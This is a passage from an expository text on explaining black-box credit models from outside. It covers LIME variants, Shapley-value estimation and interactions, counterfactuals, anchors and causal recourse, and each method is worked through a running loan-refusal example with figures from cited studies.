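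Tan and colleagues propose building the weights into the sampling by keeping each patch with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and counting all copies equally. In the loan example, dividing the weight by 3 for every replaced value is the same as keeping each of the applicant's values with probability 3/4. Given enough copies, the method gives the same answer as LIME, and they report stable results from 200 to 400 copies. At a width of 0.25, however, the probability of keeping each patch is about 0.9999999. A few hundred copies would then almost certainly all be the unaltered photograph, so agreement between runs at this setting may mean very little.

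*S-LIME* (2021) uses statistical tests to decide how many copies a stable answer requires. This can take many more queries, which matters to an outsider who pays for each one. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* keeps the random sampling but models the uncertainty of the explanation, so the reader can see it. Both approaches deal with randomness in the sample, but changing the kernel width can still change the answer, however many copies the explainer draws.

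Another variant, DLIME, uses real records instead of random copies. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to the records in the relevant cluster. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared DLIME with other variants on eight datasets. DLIME gave identical explanations every time, but its R² on California house prices was only 0.260, so a stable explanation can still be a poor approximation. DLIME also needs training data, which a rejected applicant does not have.

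### Curves, trees and formulas

Better sampling cannot help if a straight line is a poor fit to the model near the decision. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME has trouble identifying which variables matter locally when a model follows different rules in different regions. Many researchers have therefore replaced the line with a more flexible surrogate.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, use a surrogate made of straight segments that can change slope at chosen thresholds. They draw all copies from a limited region around the input, as the earlier method LEMON does. Across five datasets, three types of target model and six kernel widths, their typical error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, which uses the same kind of sampling but fits a straight line, reduced LIME's error by 47 per cent, so much of the gain came from restricting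 the sampling region. The test also favoured LEMON and the new method, because the test copies came from the same kind of region as those used to fit their surrogates.

On a credit dataset with 15 features, with a neural network as the target and LIME's default width, the typical errors were 0.650 for LIME, 0.321 for LEMON and 0.308 for the new method. LIME's surrogate was worse than always predicting a probability of 0.5, which can never be off by more than 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues note that the default width is too large to count as local. Even an error of 0.308 seems too high for a bank to rely on the surrogate when explaining a refusal.

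Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a *neural decision tree*. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies, replace its abrupt splits with gradual ones, and adjust the new splits to match the target model more closely. The method doesn't need the target model's gradients. The table shows four of their eight datasets. Stability is the average similarity between the explanations from repeated runs, and its maximum is 1.

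| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

For California house prices, the ordinary tree accounts for most of the improvement. For Ames house prices, the linear surrogate fits better than either tree, and Tan and colleagues' method, also linear, reaches 0.913. An explainer therefore has reason to try and measure several surrogates instead of assuming that the more flexible one is better.

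Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the lower stability to the tree's greater flexibility and suggest that variation between runs increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. Such variation could help an auditor who can run the method many times and check each result, but it does not help an applicant who receives a single explanation.

It is hard to tell which repair works best overall. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues nearly fifty variants. About half have no public code, and many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME, whose weaknesses are well known.

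Flexible surrogates are also harder to read. With one coefficient per feature, an applicant can see which feature counted most. With a segmented surrogate, the effect of another loan may differ above and below a threshold, and adding up the segments into one number per feature hides that difference. *LIMEtree* (2020) makes a tree agree perfectly with the target model, on the inputs its explanations rely on, by replacing the tree's predictions with the model's own outputs. For the loan, such a tree could have eight leaves and reproduce all eight scores, but it would only restate the table of combinations.

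A short formula may be a better compromise when the target model behaves simply near the case. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) provides software for SLIME, which searches for such a formula using artificial copies of the case and the nearest real records. On eight tabular datasets, with five test cases each, the formulas predicted the target model's outputs better than LIME's lines did. Given enough varied queries, this kind of search could in principle recover the bank's rule, including the term −6 × loans × missed payments. The applicant would then see the interaction itself instead of a share of it in each of two coefficients, but would have to understand a product of two variables to use it.

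## Dividing the score among the features

LIME's coefficients for the refused loan changed with the weights given to the altered copies. With Shapley values, the explainer does not choose the weights, because a few stated requirements determine them. The method takes the gap between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's and divides it among the features, which it treats as players in a game.

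### Averaging over every order

The calculation starts with the reference applicant, whose score is 42, and switches the features to the refused applicant's values one at a time until the score reaches 2. The change in the score at each switch is that feature's *marginal contribution*. Switching the loans lowers the score by 8 points if it is done before switching the missed payment, and by 14 if it is done after. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

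| Order of switching | Score along the way | Income | Loans | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, loans, missed payments | 42, 22, 14, 2 | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Income, missed payments, loans | 42, 22, 16, 2 | −20 | −14 | −6 |
| Loans, income, missed payments | 42, 34, 14, 2 | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Loans, missed payments, income | 42, 34, 22, 2 | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Missed payments, income, loans | 42, 36, 16, 2 | −20 | −14 | −6 |
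| Missed payments, loans, income | 42, 36, 22, 2 | −20 | −14 | −6 |
| Average | | −20 | −11 | −9 |

The averages add up to −40, which is the whole gap. Loans and missed payments each take half of the 6-point interaction.

The same calculation can be written without listing the orders. For feature i out of n features,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For loans, the four sets have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and contributions of −8, −8, −14 and −14, so the weighted sum is again −11.

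The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko carried over to explanations. *Efficiency* means that the attributions add up to the gap, so the applicant can read −20 as half of it. *Symmetry* means that two features with the same effect in every combination get equal attributions. *Dummy* means that a feature that never changes the output gets zero. *Additivity* means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

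Other rules lack at least one of these properties. Leave-one-out lacks efficiency, since its numbers added up to −46. Using only the first row of the table would satisfy every property except symmetry, but it would blame the missed payment for 12 points merely because it comes last.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same rule from a different set of requirements and names the resulting attributions SHAP values. One requirement, *consistency*, is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The requirements don't specify the reference input or how to remove a feature, so two explainers can report different Shapley values for the same decision and both be correct.

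The equal-weight fit in the LIME example also gave −20, −11 and −9. Its coefficients are *Banzhaf values*, which weight every combination of the other features equally, whereas Shapley values weight every order of adding the features equally. The two agree here because the lending formula has no interaction among three features.

### What a hard label costs

If the bank reveals only its decisions, the explainer can count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. In each row of the table, exactly one switch then turns approval into refusal, and the feature switched gets the entire −1. That feature is income in four of the six orders, and each of the other features in one.

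| Output used | Income | Loans | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −20 | −11 | −9 | −40 |
| Decision, approval from 20 points | −2/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1 |
| Decision, approval from 10 points | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

*On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) points out that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the Shapley value is the same as the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power. In the loan example, the features correspond to voters, and a refusal requires votes from income and at least one of the other two features.

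A strongly negative SHAP score still means that the feature's value pushes the classifier towards rejection, as *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) explains for classifiers of this kind. But loans and missed payments now look equally important.

The last row of the table shows a less obvious drawback of hard labels. If the bank lowered its approval cutoff from 20 points to 10, this applicant would still be refused with the same score, and the score-based attributions wouldn't change. The attributions from hard labels would change from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to three equal shares. Attributions from hard labels therefore depend on both the formula and the cutoff, and a reader can't separate the two effects from the numbers alone.

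### From all combinations to a regression

The formula needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to query when the model has many features. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every model. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that the task is #P-hard for neural networks, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

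KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but without a complexity penalty and with these weights:

π(S) = (n − 1) ÷ [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of combinations that keep |S| features. With 15 features, a combination that keeps one feature has a weight of 1/15, and one that keeps seven has a weight of 1/25,740. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the applicant, whereas these weights are as large near the reference applicant as near the applicant being explained. The weight is infinite when S contains all the features or none, which forces the linear model to match the target model exactly in both cases.

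In the loan example, the line must therefore give 42 for the reference applicant and 2 for the refused one. The other six combinations each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit has coefficients of −20, −11 and −9. It misses four of the eight scores by 3 points. Its R² is 0.971, slightly below the equal-weight fit's 0.985, because KernelSHAP matches the two inputs the applicant is comparing exactly and fits the combinations between them somewhat less well.

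The regression gives exact Shapley values only if it uses every combination of features. KernelSHAP also uses marginal replacement by default, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that it therefore assumes features are independent.

### Sampling, and how large the error is

*Permutation sampling* estimates the average over orders more directly.

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the reference input and switch the features to the applicant's values in that order, querying the target model after each switch.
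3. Credit each change in the output to the feature just switched.
4. Repeat with new orders and average.

Each random order gives loans a contribution of −8 or −14 with equal probability, so after 100 orders the typical error is about 0.3 points. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. With hard labels, five orders out of six give loans a contribution of zero, so reaching the same relative precision would take about 67 times as many orders as with the score.

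A simple improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. Loans come before the missed payment in one order and after it in the other, so two orders are enough to get −20, −11 and −9 exactly. Regression methods similarly pair each combination with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first replaces.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works by proving that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs of complementary combinations. For example, keeping only the applicant's loans gives a score of 34, and keeping only the income and the missed payment gives 16. If both scores were 10 points higher, no attribution would change. The paper's method, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the important interactions, then runs a regression with only the terms that can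 affect the Shapley values.

They tested OddSHAP against other estimators on models for which they could compute the exact values, using about 100 combinations per feature. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that chooses its combinations better, and RegressionMSR fits trees and then corrects for what they miss.

| Method | Film reviews (14 features) | Cancer (30 features) | Crime (101 features) |
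|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 13 | 26 | 21 |
| LeverageSHAP | 1.7 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.7 | 71 | 4.3 |
| OddSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a budget is counted in feature combinations, the number of model queries can be much larger than the number of combinations. For tabular data, Fumagalli and colleagues averaged predictions for each combination over 50 records, so one explanation in the cancer test, with 2,281 combinations, needed about 114,000 predictions.

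Newer estimators use the results so far to choose which combination to query next. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) models the outputs of untried combinations and their uncertainty, then queries the combination that should reveal most about the Shapley values. The calculations between queries could take up to 23 hours for a run of 2,048 combinations. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made this approach 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy. Averaged over 14 test problems, it had the lowest error at every limit from 256 to 8,192 combinations, and it sometimes needed only half as many as OddSHAP. It saves time overall when each combination takes at least a tenth of a second to evaluate, but at a hundredth of a second OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. Even then, an outsider who pays for every query may prefer ShapleyOG.

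These comparisons rank the estimators but do not show whether the best one is accurate enough for a particular case. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tested four text classifiers with 5,000 features each and measured KernelSHAP's largest error on any feature of a text. This error was typically 10 to 43 per cent of the text's largest attribution, depending on the classifier. For a sampling method, it was 16 to 84 per cent. Errors of that size could easily change the order of the leading features. An explainer should report an estimated error with each attribution, or at least repeat the estimate with new combinations and check that the leading features stay the same.

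### When the model is made of trees

Many models for tabular data, including credit models, add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for these models without sampling. It follows the branch that matches the applicant's value when a tree splits on a kept feature. When the split is on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

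Doing this separately for each combination of features would take too long. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents an algorithm that instead goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf. The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. Additivity allows the algorithm to treat each tree separately and add the results.

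TreeSHAP can save a great deal of processor time. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied records of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features for each visit. They estimated that a black-box method would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the attributions and more than three years to compute the interactions between features. Later work has made TreeSHAP itself faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.06 to 10.59 times on ordinary processors across 12 benchmarks, and its code is part of XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree models.

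TreeSHAP needs the splits, the values at the leaves and the number of training examples that reached each branch, but not the training records or the training code. If a bank that uses trees disclosed this information to an auditor, the auditor could calculate each feature's share of the score without thousands of queries or sampling error.

The result is exact only for a particular way of removing features. The default version uses the training counts to approximate conditional replacement, and another version treats the features as independent.

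### Interactions as separate numbers

An explainer can also report the 6 points that loans and missed payments share as a separate item. For two features i and j, and a set T of other features that already have the applicant's values, the interaction is

v(T, i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

The *Shapley interaction index* averages this over the possible sets T. For loans and missed payments, the quantity being averaged is 22 − 34 − 36 + 42 = −6 with the reference income and 2 − 14 − 16 + 22 = −6 with the applicant's income, so the index is −6. The explanation can then list −20 for income, −8 for loans, −6 for missed payments and −6 for the pair, which again add up to −40.

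With hard labels, the interactions are misleading because the cutoff produces them. The index for loans and missed payments becomes +1/2, as if the two were partly redundant, because either one is enough for a refusal once income is low. Income gets −1/2 with each of the others, although it doesn't interact with any feature in the formula.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few groups usually have much effect on a language model's output. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" positive attributions, but the two words make the sentence positive only in combination.

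SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, and looks for the few large ones. It chooses its masks so that many terms merge into fewer totals. If a total contains only one large term, further masks flip that term's sign in a pattern that identifies the features in its group. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy lines. The method can handle about 1,000 features, and on long inputs it reproduced language models' outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than single-feature methods.

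Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model, using a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time when asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. Single-word Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX showed that these acted together with "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar puzzle. The analysis needed a score for the answer "true", not just the model's answer.

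With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 queries. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by also using the fact that when a group of features has a large effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In the paper's tests, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one feature from an important group were also important. Decision trees capture such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe a model's response to a film review or a captioned image.

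Interactions computed from a fitted tree model are that model's own and may differ from the target's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add a correction estimated from the remaining differences between the two. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. However, the correction adds noise, and they recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

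All these methods depend on only a few interactions being important. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many are important, and that reading through a list of interactions takes people a long time.

### Shares, causes and advice

Critics of Shapley values object more to the conclusions people draw from them than to the arithmetic. A single number per feature combines the feature's own effect with its share of the interactions, as Lundberg and colleagues concede. The applicant cannot tell from −11 and −9 alone that the missed payment lowers the score more with each additional loan. Interaction values answer this objection for a small model, but they make the explanation longer.

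The shares also depend on what counts as a feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a duplicated feature. Suppose the bank's form records the number of loans twice. With conditional replacement, keeping either copy reveals the other, and the attributions become −20 for income, −10 for missed payments and −5 for each copy. The bank's decisions don't change, but missed payments now rank above either entry for loans. Treating the copies as one feature restores the original numbers, although grouping features is harder when they overlap only partly.

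*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a more basic objection: exact Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) develops the argument for yes-or-no functions. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a set of values that guarantees the answer but would not if any value were removed. In "1 OR 0", the 1 alone guarantees the answer, so the 0 is irrelevant. Yet if unknown values are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the 1 and −1/8 for the 0.

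The −1/8 is defensible, because learning only that one value is 0 makes a final answer of 1 less likely. Shapley values measure average influence, whereas the critics ask what guarantees the answer. Cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one are harder to defend, at least if the reader takes the ranking as a list of reasons for the decision.

The most common danger for an applicant is probably reading attributions as causes or advice. The −20 for income describes the bank's formula and does not show that low income causes people to default. The sign also does not show which way to change a feature. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) describes a model that computes x₁ − x₂², and a person whose x₂ is 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its Shapley value is −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the value is +12. In both cases, a small increase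 in x₂ lowers the person's score by the same amount.

Shapley values divide up a difference that already exists. Their defenders usually point out, fairly, that they were never meant to predict the effect of a change, but a rejected applicant often wants that prediction. The applicant can't tell from the −11 for loans that paying off one loan would raise the score only to 16, while paying off both would raise it to 30 and secure approval.

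## Finding changes and conditions that settle the decision

A *counterfactual* is a changed input for which the target model would have decided differently. Unlike Shapley values, it shows what change would have been enough to alter the decision. For the refused applicant, one counterfactual is an income of €48,000 with everything else unchanged, which raises the score to exactly 20. An *anchor*, by contrast, is a set of conditions that keeps the decision the same almost regardless of the other features. An explainer can find both with hard labels alone.

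### The nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without disclosing how the model works. The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned a similar approach as a possible way to explain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues look for the closest input x′ that produces the desired output y′:

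minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input x. The explainer solves for x′, increases λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. They suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

MAD_k is the *median absolute deviation* of feature k, which measures how much the feature typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change in a widely varying feature count for less. Adding absolute differences, rather than squared ones, favours solutions that change only a few features.

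Suppose that only income can change in the loan example, and that its MAD is €10,000. With a target score of 20, the solution is an income of 4.8 − 1/(200λ), in tens of thousands of euros. At λ = 0.01 this is €43,000, which scores 15. At λ = 1 it is €47,950, which scores 19.95 and still leads to a refusal. The explainer should therefore submit the counterfactual it finds to the model. One query can confirm that a counterfactual works, which is an advantage over attributions, but it cannot rule out that a smaller change would also have worked.

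The distance measure strongly affects which changes are found. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the results included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, earlier grades stayed the same and the exam score changed. For the two black students, race also changed to white.

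Those two counterfactuals are evidence that the predictions depended on race. The other three do not show that race was irrelevant for those students, because each describes only one way to change the result.

### Searching with gradients, scores or labels

Wachter and colleagues used gradients, so their search needed more access to the model than the paper's title suggests. Each step needs one output and its gradient. At the applicant's values, the gradient of the score is 10 points per unit of income, −14 per loan and −12 per missed payment. The search can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

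If the owner reveals scores but not gradients, the explainer can estimate the slopes by changing one feature at a time. That takes one query per feature at each step, plus one for the current input. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) instead fits a local surrogate near the current point, as LIME does, and uses its coefficients as the slopes. The loan example is easier because the score rises steadily with income. The applicant scores 2 with an income of €30,000 and would score 12 with €40,000, so two queries are enough to calculate that €48,000 is needed.

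With hard labels, the explainer can use binary search between a refused input and an approved one. For example, the model refuses the applicant at €30,000 and approves at €50,000. It also refuses at the midpoint, €40,000, so the cutoff is above that, and the next query is €45,000. Eight queries narrow the range to less than €100. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) uses binary search between many pairs of inputs with different labels, then picks the boundary point closest to the original case. Each search covers only one line between two inputs, so the total number of queries depends on how many lines the explainer tries.

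Another label-only method, Growing Spheres, draws random inputs at increasing distances from the original until the decision flips. This can take tens of thousands of queries. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) reduces the number by fitting a statistical model to the labels seen so far, which estimates the probability of each answer at untried points and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then queries the point expected to improve most on the best candidate so far.

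They compared ACE with three other methods on random forests. The table gives averages over 100 runs for one case from each of two datasets. Distances are in the features' original units, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

| Method | Diabetes: queries | Diabetes: distance | German Credit: queries | German Credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 71 | 34.1 | 68 | 7.5 |
| BayCon | 1,211 | 37.1 | 973 | 1.0 |
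| MOC | 2,038 | 59.0 | 1,436 | 4,159.5 |
| Growing Spheres | 28,013 | 5.5 | 1,005 | 2.1 |

ACE used far fewer queries, but its change for the diabetes case was six times as large as that of Growing Spheres. On 100 different diabetes cases, with the features on a common scale, ACE's average distance was 2.46, compared with 3.2 for Growing Spheres and 2.04 for BayCon. An outsider limited to 70 queries can therefore expect to find a change that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) likewise notes that none of the five black-box searches it compares guarantees the nearest counterfactual.

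### Conditions that are enough

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, looked for rules instead of changes. A rule A lists some of the original input's feature values. If z is a randomly altered copy of the input x, the rule has two measures of quality:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold, which is 0.95 in the paper. Among the anchors, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest coverage.

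1. Start with an empty rule, which every copy satisfies.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one more of the original input's values.
3. Submit copies that satisfy each candidate and count how often the decision stays the same. Spend most of the queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no remaining candidate could cover more than the best anchor found so far.

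In the loan example, suppose each feature takes the applicant's value or the reference value with equal probability.

| Applicant's values required | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 1 |
| Income 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Loans 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Missed payments 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income 3, loans 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Income 3, missed payments 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Loans 2, missed payments 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
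| All three | 1 | 1/8 |

"Income 3 and loans 2" is an anchor, and so is "income 3 and missed payments 1". Income alone is not, because the bank would approve the applicant at the same income if they had one loan and no missed payment. The two anchors tie on coverage, so the algorithm may return either. An applicant who receives only the first learns that correcting the missed payment would not be enough for approval, but not that the missed payment counted at all.

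To flip the decision, a change must break both anchors, so it must restore either income or both of the other features.

Whether a rule counts as an anchor can depend on which altered copies are used. If the copies could also have no loans, "income 3 and missed payments 1" would no longer guarantee refusal, since an applicant with no loans would score 30. "Income 3 and loans 2" would still guarantee refusal, because the score cannot exceed 14 whatever the number of missed payments.

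Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people who had studied machine learning to predict a classifier's answers on new cases, and to say "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On census income data, people who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43 per cent of cases and got all of them right. People who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89 per cent and got 68 per cent of those right. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate on this dataset, at 87 per cent with anchors and 90 per cent with LIME. Anchors have the advantage that people can see where the explanation stops applying.

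Anchors are less useful for borderline decisions. The model gave one person in the census data a 57 per cent probability of a high income, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the twelve features. A reader learns little from a rule that specific, except that almost any change could alter the answer.

They also take many queries. Confirming even one perfect rule takes about 59, because a rule with a true precision of 0.95 would keep the original decision on 59 copies in a row about 5 per cent of the time. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that the full search, which compares many rules, needs thousands of queries. Explaining one answer from the language model Llama 3 8B took 513 seconds on average. Storing partial rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to similar inputs reduced this to 59 seconds and used 87 per cent fewer samples. An auditor who explains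 hundreds of decisions could benefit from this, but an applicant with one decision has no earlier rules to reuse.

### Who chooses among the changes

Many different changes would have led to approval. The table lists five, with their distances under two assumptions about how much income varies in the population. Loans and missed payments have a typical variation of 1 under both assumptions.

| Change | Score | Distance if income's MAD is €10,000 | Distance if it is €20,000 |
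|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €48,000 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| One loan repaid, income of €34,000 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Missed payment removed, income of €36,000 | 20 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Missed payment removed, one loan repaid | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Both loans repaid | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The nearest change depends on a population statistic that doesn't reflect this applicant's circumstances. Someone with savings may find it easiest to repay both loans, which is among the most distant options in the table. Calculating the distance also requires data on other people. If most of them have no missed payments, the MAD of that feature is zero, so the formula divides by zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases.

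Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several different counterfactuals, which their method can find by starting from different random points. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) also recommends searching for a varied set, warning that the nearest change can resemble an adversarial example, a small edit that crosses the model's boundary without making a meaningful difference. A varied set seems the better default for applicants, though whoever selects the set still decides which options they see.

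An explainer can also rule out implausible candidates. ACE keeps features such as age and sex fixed and discards candidates that look like outliers. More plausible counterfactuals can be further from the original, however. On the German Credit case, ACE's counterfactuals scored 0.94 out of 1 for plausibility, compared with 0.23 for BayCon's, but BayCon's were closer to the original.

How useful a change is also depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so "no missed payment" is useless as advice if the record is right. If the record is wrong, the two rows that remove the missed payment may be the most useful in the table, because they show what the applicant would gain by having the record corrected.

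### From a changed form to a changed life

Advice on how to reverse a decision is called *recourse*. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual describes the situation a person needs to reach but not the actions that would get them there. The loan counterfactual assumes that the applicant can earn more while everything else on the form stays the same.

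Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can fail. Their imaginary lender approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs

0.5 ÷ (1 − α)

When half of any extra income goes on spending, the required rise doubles to 1. When all of it does, no rise is enough.

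Causal recourse recommends actions instead of feature values and calculates their effects. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes three steps: infer the person's unrecorded circumstances from the data, set the feature the person would change, and recompute the features that depend on it. This requires a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, which even full access to the weights of the bank's model would not provide. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), for example, assumes such a causal model is available.

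Unrecorded circumstances may also change before the person tries again. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam, attends office hours as advised, and retakes it after a different amount of sleep. Estimating how far such circumstances persist requires data on the same people before and after they acted, which a lender could collect but an outsider usually could not.

Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that treating features as independent is sensible when people are checking their records for errors. Their defence works for explanation, because "with €48,000 on the form, the model would have approved" is true even if a higher income would have changed the applicant's spending, but it does not make the statement reliable advice.

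### Advice that expires

Advice can also fail when the bank updates its model before the applicant reapplies. If the cutoff rose from 20 to 22, an income of €48,000 would no longer be enough, but repaying both loans would still work because it gives a score of 30.

Kostrzewa and Zięba measured this problem by testing the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of model change, including retraining on resampled data, new network designs and small random changes to the weights. One of their four datasets was HELOC, which contains home-equity credit records. The table shows how many of the counterfactuals that worked on the original model also worked on the changed ones. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in MADs.

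| Method | Main access needed | Still valid on HELOC | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | Gradients | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest approved record | Other people's records | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | Weights | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | Retrained versions of the model | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | Weights | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | Probabilities and training records | 100.0% | 0.959 |

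Nearly half of the first method's recommendations failed, although most of the model changes were modest. Across the four datasets, even retraining on resampled data altered only 4.9 per cent of decisions. The recommendations probably failed because a search for the nearest change stops just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary is enough to reverse the result. RobX moves the counterfactual further past the boundary. It queries the model on 1,000 slightly altered copies of a candidate, and if their probabilities are too low or vary too much, it moves the candidate towards a real approved case. The resulting changes were about twice as large.

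APΔS seems to avoid this drawback on HELOC, but not on every dataset. Its counterfactuals are designed to stay valid under small changes to the network's weights. On a breast cancer dataset, 94 per cent did, but only 11 per cent stayed valid when the network was retrained from a different random start. A robustness guarantee is therefore of little use to an applicant unless it covers the kind of update the bank is likely to make.

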